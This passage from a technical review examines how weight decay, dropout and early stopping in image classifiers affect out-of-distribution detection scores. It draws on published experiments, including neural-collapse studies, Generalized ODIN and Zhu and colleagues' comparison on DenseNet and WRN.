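Zhao and colleagues also tested the link in about 3,900 training runs with small convolutional networks on three image datasets. Larger weight decay produced stronger collapse, until the decay was so large that the networks no longer trained. The way decay was applied also mattered. Adam, a common training algorithm, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. The original version adds the decay term to the gradient before this division, while AdamW applies decay to the weights separately. On Fashion-MNIST,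 a set of clothing images, NC1 ended at 0.04 with Adam and 0.20 with AdamW.

In another experiment, they mixed the two forms of decay while keeping the total strength at 0.0005. Collapse grew stronger as the share of Adam's form increased, but validation accuracy barely changed. An engineer who tunes weight decay by held-out accuracy could therefore end up with quite different feature geometry without noticing.

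Stronger weight decay does not always produce more neural collapse. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained a fully connected network on handwritten digits at four strengths of decay, with three runs at each strength, and counted a run as collapsed once NC1 fell below 0.01.

| Weight decay $\lambda$ | Runs that collapsed | Average epoch of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 3 of 3 | 380 |
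| 0.00005 | 3 of 3 | 290 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 297 |
| 0.0005 | 0 of 3 | none |

At the strongest setting, NC1 stalled at about 0.03. A residual network in the same paper did collapse at that strength ($\lambda = 0.001$) on CIFAR-10 with a different training algorithm, so the setting is not too high for every network. In the runs that collapsed, the average length of the feature vectors at the point of collapse was between 0.98 and 1.08 at every strength. Decay therefore changed how soon the network collapsed but hardly changed the final scale of its features.

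Rupa had to switch from the usual classification loss to squared error after 200 epochs to get these results. With the usual loss alone, NC1 stayed above 0.076 for 600 epochs. Many ordinary classifiers are probably only partly collapsed, and weight decay changes how collapsed they are.

### Does collapse help detection?

Contraction of the ID features should help detection if the OOD features don't move. Suppose the ID features of a class lie up to 1 unit from their average and an OOD image lies 1.5 units away. If the ID features contract to within 0.1 units and the OOD image doesn't move, a distance score separates them easily. But the same network computes both sets of features, and it may pull the OOD image towards the class average as well, which ordinary training doesn't prevent.

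The best evidence in favour comes from Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and measured detection with the energy score on eight OOD sets. They added a projector to the main body of each network (the encoder). The projector consists of two layers with fixed weights that encourage neural collapse.

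| Network | NC1, encoder | NC1, projector | FPR95, encoder | FPR95, projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 2.175 | 0.393 | 87.62% | 65.10% |
| ResNet18 | 1.762 | 0.341 | 86.17% | 69.70% |
| ViT-T | 5.769 | 2.748 | 90.89% | 83.16% |

The more collapsed layers detected OOD inputs better in all three networks. Across the layers of VGG17, the correlation between collapse and detection was 0.77. But the projector comes later in the network than the encoder, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of collapse from that of depth. A cleaner test compared a fixed projector with a trainable one in the same position. The fixed projector was more collapsed (NC1 of 0.393 against 0.498) and detected OOD inputs better (FPR95 of 65.10% against 74.00%).

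In some of Harun and colleagues' other results, lower NC1 did not accompany better detection. A one-layer projector had a slightly lower NC1 (0.375) than a two-layer one but a far worse FPR95 (87.37%). Its class averages were less evenly spaced, so contraction within classes may not be enough for good detection. For ViT-T, the full method improved FPR95 from 90.17% to 83.16% compared with an ordinary network, although NC1 rose from 2.467 to 2.748. The main experiments all used a weight decay of 0.05, so they test the effect of collapse rather than the effect of changing weight decay.

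Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, found the opposite effect on CIFAR-10. Ray trained a ResNet-18 with and without CenterLoss, an extra training term that pulls features towards their class averages. CenterLoss improved classification accuracy but lowered AUROC, averaged over house numbers, unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes and random noise, from 94.83% to 93.66%. Ray attributes the drop to very tight clusters, which narrow the margins between classes and distort the covariance that the Mahalanobis distance needs. The difference is just over one point, and the detector's final stage had trained on other house-number images, so this is weaker evidence than the title suggests. CenterLoss also tightens clusters much more directly than weight decay does.

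*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) raises the same concern, arguing that collapse concentrates the features in the directions that separate the training classes and so makes the network insensitive to simple geometric structures in OOD inputs. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Haas, Yolland and Rabus for the claim that features close to collapse make OOD inputs harder to separate, whereas Harun and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that collapse helps.

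The choice of score may explain part of the disagreement, since Harun and colleagues used energy and Ray built on Mahalanobis distance. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores across convolutional networks and vision transformers. Scores that use class averages or decision boundaries did relatively better on more collapsed networks, while scores based on gradients or the overall shape of the feature distribution did relatively better on less collapsed ones.

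Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier fitted a predictor on VGG-13 that shortlisted detectors using only measurements of collapse, then applied it to ResNet-18. Compared with always using the strongest single detector, the shortlist reduced the gap to the best available detector by 55–80%. These results suggest that changing weight decay could favour one score and harm another on the same network. They do not show whether collapse raises or lowers detection overall, because they rank detectors only within a network.

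### Training a DenseNet without weight decay

*Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhou, 2022) compares DenseNet classifiers trained with a weight decay of 0.0001 and with none. The OOD sets were cropped and resized images from TinyImageNet and LSUN, plus the scene dataset iSUN. The table gives AUROC.

| OOD set | CIFAR-10, with decay | CIFAR-10, without | CIFAR-100, with decay | CIFAR-100, without |
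|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 98.2% | 98.9% | 96.1% | 97.1% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 96.8% | 97.7% | 94.5% | 96.7% |
| LSUN, cropped | 99.2% | 99.4% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| LSUN, resized | 97.0% | 97.2% | 93.8% | 96.8% |
| iSUN | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.1% | 96.1% |

Removing weight decay improved AUROC in eight of the ten comparisons. Average AUROC rose from 97.6% to 98.0% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and from 95.1% to 96.9% with CIFAR-100. But classification accuracy fell from 95% to 91% on CIFAR-10 and from 77% to 72% on CIFAR-100. An engineer choosing by held-out accuracy would keep weight decay and get slightly worse detection.

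Zhou's score is unusual. The method compresses the classifier's features into logits and then into softmax probabilities, and trains two small networks to reverse these steps. An input scores high if both reconstructions are accurate and its top probability is high. The method assumes that the classifier is extremely confident about ID images. Zhou removed weight decay because it stops the classifier from minimising the classification loss completely. Removing it might not help a score that doesn't assume such high confidence.

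Zhou reports one value per setting, so chance could explain the differences of a few tenths of a point on CIFAR-10, but it is less likely to explain the three-point gains on CIFAR-100. Both DenseNets also used dropout at a rate of 0.2, and removing weight decay may have a different effect without dropout. Zhu and colleagues also compared weight-decay settings, and a later section compares their results with those for dropout and early stopping.

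When Zhou removed weight decay, the drop in accuracy depended on the architecture. A Wide-ResNet lost only about one point on each dataset, and Zhou concludes that the method works best with classifiers that depend less on weight decay.

*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) also removes weight decay, but only from the last layer. Its detector scores the angle between an input's features and each class's weight vector. The length of the weight vector doesn't change the angle, so decay in that layer can only affect the scores through its influence on training. But one architecture in the paper's tests did better with last-layer decay than without it.

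### When weight decay is too strong

With too much weight decay a classifier underfits, meaning that it cannot fit even its training data. Under plain gradient descent, a weight settles where the pull of decay equals the push of the loss:

$$\lambda\,|w| = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|$$

If the right-hand side never exceeds $g$, the weight can settle no higher than $g/\lambda$, so increasing $\lambda$ tenfold lowers this limit tenfold. When weight decay is strong enough, the limit falls below the value needed to distinguish the classes. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with Adam, this happened at strengths above 0.05, where the networks did not train.

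With extreme weight decay, all the weights are close to zero and every input gets almost the same logits. With ten classes and no biases, the maximum softmax probability is about 0.1 for every input, and AUROC should be close to 50%. The features also become nearly identical, so switching to a distance score would not help much.

Detection can get worse well before that point. A classifier that has only partly learned its classes gives many ordinary ID images low scores that overlap with those of OOD images. Smaller logits also change what the softmax and energy scores measure, as in the example of inputs A and B. Unlike the late decline in detection, severe underfitting is easy to notice because it also lowers accuracy on held-out ID data.

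## How dropout acts on detection scores

Dropout can affect OOD detection in two ways. When used to reduce overfitting, it sets random activations to zero during training and is turned off when the trained network scores an input. Engineers can also leave it on after training and use it as a detection method, called Monte Carlo dropout. They pass the same input through the network many times with different random masks and measure how much the outputs vary. Monte Carlo dropout doesn't change the trained weights, so its success is not evidence that training with dropout improves detection.

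### How masking spreads evidence over many features

Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct class a lead $L$ over the other, and each feature $j$ contributes $c_j$ to that lead. Dropout at rate $p$ just before the last layer leaves the average lead unchanged but makes it vary from one training step to the next:

$$\text{Var}(L) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2$$

With $p = 0.5$, a lead of 10 that comes from a single feature becomes either 0 or 20. The average loss is 0.35, compared with 0.00005 without dropout. If the same lead comes from 25 features that contribute 0.4 each, its standard deviation is 2 and the average loss is about 0.0003. Training with dropout therefore favours networks that spread their evidence over many features.

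Spreading the evidence could help detection. An OOD image that shares five of those 25 features with a class gets a lead of 2, while a typical ID image gets 10. In a network that relies on one feature, any OOD image with that feature gets the full 10. But spreading the evidence can also hurt detection by raising the lead of an OOD image that lacks the decisive feature. Such an image gets no lead in the one-feature network, but it may share several minor features with the class and get a moderate lead in the other network. Spreading the evidence may also halve the lead of an ID photograph of a half-hidden dog.

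Dropout affects confidence differently from weight decay. When the random variation is small, it raises the average loss by about

$$\frac{1}{2}\,q(1-q)\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2$$

where $q$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The factor $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 when $q$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $q$ is 0.99. Weight decay pulls on a weight however confident the network is, whereas this penalty almost disappears for images that the network classifies confidently. Training can reduce it by spreading the evidence or by making the logits larger, so dropout doesn't necessarily make a network less confident. The penalty also applies only to training images, so it puts no direct limit on the confidence of OOD images.

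### A dropout rate of 0.7 in Generalized ODIN

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, compared networks trained with and without dropout and found that the effect depended on the score. They replaced the usual last layer with a ratio:

$$f_k(x) = \frac{h_k(x)}{g(x)}$$

Here $h_k(x)$ measures how well the features match class $k$, and $g(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the same features. The network classifies with $f_k$, but the detection score is the largest $h_k$. The idea is that a small $g$ can turn a weak match into a confident classification, so $h_k$ can stay low for unfamiliar inputs.

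There are three versions, which differ in how they compare the features $z$ with the class vector $w_k$. DeConf-I uses the inner product $w_k \cdot z$ plus a bias, DeConf-E the negative squared Euclidean distance, and DeConf-C the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Hsu and colleagues trained each version on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34, with and without a dropout rate of 0.7 on the features that enter this last stage. They ran each setting three times and tested it on six sets of real images and two sets of random noise. Averaging their AUROC values gives:

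| Score | All eight sets, no dropout | All eight sets, dropout | Six image sets, no dropout | Six image sets, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeConf-I | 72.3% | 85.1% | 82.6% | 85.3% |
| DeConf-E | 95.1% | 88.3% | 93.5% | 85.9% |
| DeConf-C | 94.2% | 84.8% | 92.5% | 86.8% |
| Ordinary classifier, softmax | 72.5% | 78.1% | 76.6% | 75.1% |

Most of DeConf-I's improvement with dropout comes from noise inputs. Its AUROC on Gaussian noise rose from 31.9%, far worse than chance, to 84.2%. On real images, dropout raised AUROC by about four to seven points on four sets but lowered it from 89.6% to 83.2% on house numbers. DeConf-E and DeConf-C got worse on all eight sets, although DeConf-E lost only 0.1 points on one. Without dropout, both detected OOD inputs better than any of the three versions did with it.

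The ordinary classifier is the closest of these to what most engineers use. Dropout lowered its AUROC on every image set, but by less than three points, and results on some sets varied more than that between runs. There is therefore little sign that dropout helped or harmed the softmax score on real images.

Dropout can have opposite effects on two scores from the same network. In Hsu and colleagues' tests of DeConf-E, dropout raised the average AUROC of the $g(x)$ score from 46.6% to 82.5% but lowered that of the distance-based score by seven points. Dropout also improved the $g(x)$ score in the other two versions of DeConf.

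Held-out accuracy did not reliably identify the best dropout setting for detection. Dropout raised ID accuracy from 76.2% to 77.2% for DeConf-E and from 75.8% to 77.2% for DeConf-C, but it lowered their AUROC by seven to nine points. For DeConf-I, dropout raised accuracy from 76.0% to 77.4% and also improved detection.

### Was DeConf-I overfitting?

Hsu and colleagues suggest that overfitting caused DeConf-I's poor detection on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, which has 5,000 per class, DeConf-I reached an average AUROC of 97.0% without dropout. When they varied the number of training images and classes, DeConf-I networks with dropout detected OOD inputs much better than those without it. With dropout, the $h$ and $g$ scores also performed similarly, which they take as further evidence of overfitting.

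More training data generally helped the other detectors tested as well. The Mahalanobis score needed the least data, while the DeConf versions generally did better when data was plentiful.

The small gain in ID accuracy fits this explanation, but the evidence is indirect. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, which makes detection harder regardless of overfitting. Dropout also changes which features the network uses, so an improvement with dropout doesn't prove that overfitting was the problem. Because the experiment used only one dropout rate, it cannot show whether a lower rate would have helped DeConf-I without harming the other two versions.

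### Does masking disturb distances?

Hsu and colleagues suggest that DeConf-E and DeConf-C decline because masking part of the features disturbs the distance to the class centres. If the features and the class centre are both (1, 1, 1, 1), a dropout rate of 0.5 might turn the features into (2, 0, 2, 0). The inner product stays at 4, but the squared distance rises from 0 to 4 and the cosine falls from 1 to 0.71.

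This is plausible but incomplete, because dropout was off when the networks scored test images. Any harm must come from the features that the network learned during training. The squared distance to class $k$ is

$$\lVert z - w_k \rVert^2 = \lVert z \rVert^2 - 2\,w_k \cdot z + \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

In the example, masking changes only $\lVert z \rVert^2$, which rises from 4 to 8. This term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax and does not affect the training loss. Masking typically shrinks the cosines for all classes by a similar factor, and a smaller $g$ can make up for that. The disturbance in the example may therefore have little effect on training.

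Another result is evidence against the idea that dropout generally harms distances. Hsu and colleagues trained classifiers that used Euclidean distance or cosine without dividing by $g$. Their average AUROC on the six image sets rose with dropout from 74.3% to 76.0% for distance and from 62.2% to 67.1% for cosine. However, their detection score was probably the softmax probability, which depends on differences between classes rather than on the distance itself. A direct test would measure how closely ID and OOD features cluster around the class centres in networks trained at several dropout rates.

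### Other experiments with training dropout

Little published work from 2025 or 2026 isolates the effect of the training dropout rate on OOD detection. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier come closest. They trained VGG-13 networks with and without dropout on four image datasets, using three training methods, and turned dropout off for scoring. For each detection score, they chose the setting that worked best on held-out ID data.

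The choice of whether to use dropout depended on the score. For CTM, which compares the direction of an input's features with that of each class, networks without dropout were selected in all 12 combinations of dataset and training method. For the energy score, networks with dropout were selected in seven of the 12. This resembles the Generalized ODIN result, where dropout harmed the cosine score and helped the inner product. However, the selection was based on how well each score separated correct from incorrect classifications of ID images, so it is not evidence about OOD inputs.

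Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared matched pairs of networks and found that the link between neural collapse and detector rankings varied with the training method rather than the dropout setting. Dropout may therefore influence feature geometry less than the choice of loss does, at least in these networks.

A related method adds a second training objective to dropout. *Self-Knowledge Distillation via Dropout* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) applies two random masks to the same features and penalises differences between the two predictions. With ODIN as the detector and CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the method lowered average FPR95 from 79.0% to 70.0% but barely changed average AUROC (81.1% to 81.5%). With house numbers as the OOD data, AUROC fell from 82.9% to 79.1% even though FPR95 improved. The paper compares the method with ordinary dropout only on classification accuracy, so the improvement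 in detection may come from the extra objective instead of the masking.

The next section reports the results of Zhu and colleagues, who tested ordinary dropout alongside weight decay and early stopping. The section on ImageNet models covers dropout in vision transformers, which are often trained with other strong regularization.

### Dropout left on at test time

Monte Carlo dropout relies on the idea that many different networks could fit the same training data. These networks should agree on inputs similar to the training data, where the data constrain their answers, but may disagree on other inputs. Gal and Ghahramani gave this idea a formal basis in 2016 by showing that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, which keeps a distribution over possible weights instead of one best setting. Each random dropout mask then gives one sample from that distribution.

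Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks*, use the method as follows:

1. Train a classifier with dropout, here at a rate of 0.1.
2. Leave dropout on and pass the input through the network 32 times, with new random masks each time.
3. Record the softmax probabilities and the activations of each layer in every pass.
4. Measure how much the 32 sets of probabilities disagree, and how far apart the 32 activation vectors lie in each layer.
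5. Combine these measurements into one detection score.

The usual measure of disagreement is mutual information. It is the entropy $H$ of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

$$I = H\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t\Big) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the list of class probabilities from pass $t$, and $T$ is the number of passes. Entropy is high when the probabilities are even and low when one class dominates. If two passes give the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.69. Each pass has an entropy of 0.33, so the mutual information is about 0.37. If both passes give (0.5, 0.5), the average is the same but the mutual information is zero. In the first case, the sampled networks give conflicting predictions. In the second, they both assign equal probability to the two classes, as they might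 for an ambiguous ID image.

### Why the choice of distance mattered

Nguyen and colleagues also wanted to use the spread of the activations, assuming that OOD inputs would produce more scattered vectors. They measured the spread with Euclidean distance, as earlier work had. On LeNet5, a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, the OOD images had a smaller spread than the digits.

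This happened because OOD inputs tended to produce shorter activation vectors. Suppose two passes of an ID image give vectors of length 10 that are 10 degrees apart, and two passes of an OOD image give vectors of length 4 that are 20 degrees apart. The Euclidean distance is 1.74 for the ID image and 1.39 for the OOD image, although the OOD vectors differ more in direction. Cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle, ignores length and is 0.015 for the ID image and 0.060 for the OOD image. In the experiment, the OOD images also had the larger spread when measured by cosine distance.

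The Euclidean result also depended on how long the network had trained. After 10 epochs it was the reverse of what the method assumes. After 100 epochs the OOD images did tend to have the larger spread, but the two groups still overlapped a lot. Longer training therefore made this score more useful, unlike most scores in the experiments on early stopping. Test accuracy did not reflect the change, since it was almost identical after 10 and 100 epochs (98.85% and 98.82%).

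To combine the measurements, Nguyen and colleagues trained a second, simpler classifier on labelled ID and OOD examples, then tested it on a different OOD set. In one test, they trained a random forest on 1,000 images of digits and 1,000 of clothing, then used it to detect images of letters. Adding the cosine spread to three measurements of the softmax outputs raised AUROC from 95.9% to 98.5%. With only ten training examples of each kind, AUROC rose from 93.8% to 96.3%. Because this method requires labelled OOD examples, it addresses a different task from detection with ID data alone.

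### Gains from test-time dropout are not gains from training with it

In the test on letters, both AUROC values came from the same network, which was trained with dropout. The baseline also used 32 random passes. The gain therefore shows that the activations contain useful information beyond the softmax outputs. The test did not measure whether a network trained without dropout would have done better or worse.

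*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) reports that 30 passes with dropout on detected unfamiliar classes better than the ordinary single-pass softmax score, especially when those classes were easy to detect. This is a reason to consider extra passes if a network already contains dropout layers and the extra computation is acceptable, but not a reason to train the next network with more dropout.

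Other detectors can outperform test-time dropout even on a suitable network. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) compared methods for finding unfamiliar objects in parts of an image and found that the maximum logit, which needs only one pass, clearly outperformed all the others, including test-time dropout. More recent work has moved away from a single fixed dropout rate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) uses a method called Rate-In as a baseline. For each input and layer, Rate-In searches for the largest dropout rate that keeps information loss below a set limit. ID inputs should tolerate higher rates than OOD inputs, so the rate helps tell them apart.

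Measuring dropout's effect as an overfitting control requires training networks with and without it, then scoring all of them with dropout off. Comparing one pass of an ordinary network with 30 passes of a dropout network would mix the effect of training with the effect of averaging many predictions. Training with dropout can also change how well Monte Carlo dropout works, because it teaches a network to give similar outputs under different masks, but only on ID images. If that stability extends to OOD images, outputs will vary less across the random passes and Monte Carlo dropout will lose some of its signal. Otherwise, the difference in variation between ID and OOD images will grow. Testing this would require training networks at several dropout rates and scoring each with both a single pass and many random ones.

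## The three controls compared in the same experiment

The experiments described so far used different networks, datasets and detection scores, so we can't use them to rank early stopping, weight decay and dropout. Zhu and colleagues tested all three in one experiment, in an appendix to their paper on the late decline in detection. They concluded that most of these methods bring "limited benefits" for detection, which fits their results for one of the two networks they tested. On the other network, moderate weight decay and dropout both improved detection considerably.

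### Design and results

Zhu and colleagues trained DenseNet-101 and WRN-40-4 on CIFAR-10 with the same 100-epoch cosine schedule and default weight decay of 0.0001 as in their main experiments. For the comparison they raised weight decay to 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, set the dropout rate to 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, or stopped early according to accuracy. They scored every network with both energy and ODIN. The energy results were as follows, with all values in per cent:

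| Setting | DenseNet FPR95 | DenseNet AUROC | DenseNet accuracy | WRN FPR95 | WRN AUROC | WRN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.30 | 92.72 | 93.67 | 58.47 | 87.69 | 93.86 |
| Early stopping | 37.84 | 92.75 | 93.69 | 67.61 | 88.07 | 93.99 |
| Weight decay 0.001 | 47.38 | 90.68 | 94.26 | 50.95 | 89.25 | 93.91 |
| Weight decay 0.01 | 47.64 | 90.86 | 92.07 | 50.23 | 89.77 | 93.16 |
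| Weight decay 0.1 | 65.08 | 86.78 | 88.53 | 63.54 | 86.97 | 89.88 |
| Dropout 0.3 | 51.23 | 90.52 | 90.05 | 52.16 | 89.74 | 93.22 |
| Dropout 0.4 | 68.17 | 84.29 | 82.55 | 51.13 | 89.94 | 94.20 |
| Dropout 0.5 | 68.17 | 83.29 | 75.31 | 52.76 | 90.09 | 93.91 |

The baseline already uses weight decay, and Zhu and colleagues write that it also uses dropout, though the appendix gives no rate. The weight-decay rows therefore compare strong decay with weak decay, and none omits it. The strongest setting, a decay of 0.1, is extreme. At a learning rate of 0.1, it shrinks every weight by 1% at each step, so a weight that received no gradient would halve in 69 steps.

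The appendix describes the stopping rule only with the word "accuracy", which presumably means keeping the checkpoint with the highest accuracy. On DenseNet, the early-stopped network reached 93.69% accuracy and the baseline 93.67%, a difference of two images if the figures come from a single run on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. The chosen checkpoint probably came from near the end of training, well after detection had peaked, which would explain why FPR95 hardly changed.

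The early-stopping results in Zhu and colleagues' comparison provide little evidence about stopping much earlier, because accuracy was still rising when detection began to decline. In one test of a generative model, *OOD Detection with immature Models* reports an AUROC of 63.1% after 50 epochs and 55.0% after full training.

### Opposite effects on the two networks

On DenseNet, all six settings with stronger weight decay or dropout worsened FPR95 by 9 to 30 points. On WRN, five of the six improved it by about 6 to 8 points, and only the extreme weight decay of 0.1 worsened it. AUROC improved or worsened along with FPR95 in all twelve cases.

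The ranking of the controls also differs between the two networks. With each control at its best setting, DenseNet had its lowest FPR95 with early stopping (37.84%), then weight decay (47.38%), then dropout (51.23%). On WRN, weight decay (50.23%) and dropout (51.13%) had much lower FPR95 than early stopping (67.61%). The order of weight decay and dropout on WRN means little, because their FPR95 differs by less than a point and dropout has the better AUROC. Picking the best of three settings also lowers the reported FPR95 of both, by about 1.7 points on average if equally good settings vary with a standard deviation of two points.

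Choosing a setting by ID accuracy can either worsen or improve OOD detection. Among these DenseNets, a weight decay of 0.001 gives the highest ID accuracy, raising it from 93.67% to 94.26%, but worsens FPR95 by 9 points. For WRN, a dropout rate of 0.4 gives the highest ID accuracy in the table above and improves FPR95 by 7 points.

Network size is one possible explanation. WRN-40-4 has about nine million weights, while a DenseNet of this depth has fewer than one million in its usual CIFAR form. A larger network has more capacity to fit details of the training images, so regularisation may help it more and harm it less. The accuracy results for dropout fit this idea fairly well, since a rate of 0.5 lowered DenseNet's accuracy by 18 points but didn't lower WRN's. But size doesn't explain why a weight decay of 0.001 improved DenseNet's accuracy and still harmed its detection.

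The same dropout rate may also disrupt a DenseNet much more than a wide residual network. The standard DenseNet applies dropout after almost every convolution, and all later layers in the same block receive the masked outputs. A wide residual network normally applies it once per block, or 18 times in WRN-40-4, and each block has a shortcut that carries its input past the mask. The appendix does not specify where the dropout layers were. If both networks followed the standard designs, DenseNet would need a rate much lower than 0.3 for a fair comparison with WRN at 0.3.

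These explanations are based on only two architectures, which differ in many ways besides their size and where dropout is placed. Comparing DenseNets of different widths would isolate the effect of size from that of design.

### Baselines that do not match

The comparison gives one value per setting, with no error bars. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhu and colleagues report averages over several runs for the same networks and scores. Some of these differ from the baselines in the comparison by more than the reported spread between runs:

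| Network and score | Baseline FPR95 in the comparison | Average over several runs |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, energy | 38.30% | 42.69% ± 1.31 |
| DenseNet, ODIN | 40.74% | 42.31% ± 1.38 |
| WRN, energy | 58.47% | 58.47% ± 1.94 |
| WRN, ODIN | 60.13% | 65.68% ± 0.77 |

The DenseNet baseline is also less accurate than the average (93.67% against 94.01% ± 0.08), so it probably comes from a separate run. For WRN with the energy score, the baseline is the average. The comparison therefore seems to mix single runs with averages.

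Using the averages as baselines changes the size of the following effects but not their direction. On DenseNet with energy, the harm from a weight decay of 0.001 shrinks from 9.1 to 4.7 points, and the harm from a dropout rate of 0.3 from 12.9 to 8.5. On WRN with ODIN, the gains from the five moderate settings grow from roughly 3–7 points to 8–13.

The measured effect of early stopping, by contrast, depends on the baseline used. On WRN with ODIN, early stopping worsens FPR95 by 5.0 points against the baseline in the comparison but improves it by 0.6 points against the average. On DenseNet with energy, it improves FPR95 by 0.5 points against the baseline in the comparison and by 4.9 points against the average. The 0.5-point gain is probably the fairer figure, since the early-stopped and baseline checkpoints have nearly identical accuracies, which suggests that they came from the same run.

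The mismatches also show roughly how much results can vary under the same settings. DenseNets apparently trained the same way differ by 4.4 points on energy FPR95, and WRNs by 5.6 points on ODIN. A single difference of four or five points is therefore weak evidence, even though it is several times the reported spread.

All six DenseNets with stronger controls had a worse FPR95 than either baseline with both the energy and ODIN scores, and all five WRNs with moderate controls had a better one. This pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is stronger evidence than any one row because each setting of weight decay or dropout needed its own training run. However, the two scores come from the same networks, so their agreement does not count as a second experiment.

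### Early stopping on WRN

Early stopping on WRN improved energy AUROC from 87.69% to 88.07% but worsened FPR95 from 58.47% to 67.61%. A small group of low-scoring ID images could explain this, as with Models A and B earlier.

AUROC can improve while FPR95 worsens if the classifier ranks most ID images slightly better but a small group of difficult ones much worse. Suppose the lowest-scoring tenth of the ID images each fall below another 9% of the OOD images. FPR95 worsens by 9 points, but AUROC loses only 0.9 points because just a tenth of the ID images moved down. If each of the other ID images rises above another 1.4% of the OOD images, AUROC gains about 1.3 points, for a net gain of 0.4.

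The AUROC gain is smaller than the 0.54-point spread between runs. The FPR95 loss is almost five times the 1.94-point spread between runs, but early stopping may not have caused it. The baseline is an average over runs, while the early-stopped network may come from a single run that happened to detect badly. Cheng and colleagues found that detection performance can also change sharply between late checkpoints. Comparing the selected checkpoint with the last checkpoint of the same run would isolate the effect of the stopping rule.

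The early-stopped WRN's energy FPR95 of 67.61% could also be a misprint, since 57.61% would fit its other figures. With ODIN, its AUROC of 83.80% and FPR95 of 65.13% were each about half a point better than the average over several runs, and its energy AUROC was 0.4 points better. Early stopping is also the only control on WRN for which energy had a worse FPR95 than ODIN.

Only the original records could confirm a misprint, but the row is too doubtful to use as evidence that early stopping harms detection by nine points. If the correct value is 57.61%, early stopping made almost no difference on either network. Early stopping would still rank last on WRN, because moderate weight decay and dropout both reached an FPR95 between 50% and 53%.

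### How limited were the benefits?

Zhu and colleagues argue that the controls have a different aim from their method, Unleashing Mask, which fine-tunes a finished network to undo part of its late training. They also write that most of the controls reduce accuracy more than Unleashing Mask does. The DenseNet results support both points. Only early stopping improved detection, and five of the seven settings ended with lower accuracy than Unleashing Mask.

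On WRN, the results are less favourable to their argument. With the energy score, Unleashing Mask lowered FPR95 by 18.1 points. A weight decay of 0.01 lowered it by 8.2 points and a dropout rate of 0.4 by 7.3, so each of these ordinary settings alone achieved over 40% of Unleashing Mask's improvement. Six of the seven control settings also kept higher accuracy than Unleashing Mask, whose accuracy fell to 92.68%.

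The gap was smaller with ODIN. Unleashing Mask reached an FPR95 of 50.97% and an AUROC of 89.61%, while a dropout rate of 0.5 reached 53.07% and 89.13%. But the dropout network had higher accuracy, at 93.91%. Dropout would be a reasonable alternative for someone training a WRN from scratch to use with ODIN.

The paper's second method, UMAP, prunes a network instead of fine-tuning it. With energy on WRN, it had the same FPR95 as a weight decay of 0.01 (50.23%) and a lower AUROC than all five moderate control settings. With ODIN on WRN, its FPR95 was 46.96%, lower than that of every control. The matching 50.23% values may be a coincidence or a copying error. The comparison also gives the same energy FPR95, 68.17%, for DenseNet with dropout rates of 0.4 and 0.5.

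Zhu and colleagues' stronger argument is practical. Their methods start from an already trained network, while changing weight decay or dropout requires retraining. This matters to someone who has downloaded a network or used a lot of computing time to train one. But the improvement on WRN is still not small, and "limited benefits" describes an average over two networks that responded in opposite ways.

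### Energy and ODIN on the same networks

The ODIN results help to rule out one explanation for the effect of weight decay. Zhu and colleagues used a temperature $T$ of 10,000. At such a high temperature, and leaving aside ODIN's small change to the input, the score for $K$ classes is approximately

$$S_{\text{ODIN}}(x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{f_{\max}(x) - \bar f(x)}{T}\right)$$

Here $f_{\max}$ is the largest logit and $\bar f$ is the average. The score ranks inputs by the gap between them. Dividing every logit by the same number shrinks all the gaps by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

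A weight decay of 0.001 nevertheless worsened DenseNet's ODIN FPR95 from 40.74% to 48.95%. Uniformly smaller logits cannot cause that, so unless this was chance, the stronger decay probably changed the gaps of ID and OOD images by different amounts, or changed the features in a way that brought the two groups closer. On WRN, the same decay improved ODIN FPR95 slightly, from 60.13% to 57.42%, so the relative changes between ID and OOD images went the other way.

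The controls also affected which score was better. On the baseline DenseNet, energy had a lower FPR95 than ODIN. With stronger weight decay or dropout, ODIN was better in five of the six cases. For example, a dropout rate of 0.3 raised FPR95 by 12.9 points for energy and 5.8 for ODIN. When logits are fairly large, the energy score is close to the largest logit, so it includes the average level of the logits, which ODIN subtracts. If these controls made that level less informative on DenseNet, energy would get worse by more than ODIN. But ODIN also changes the input, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

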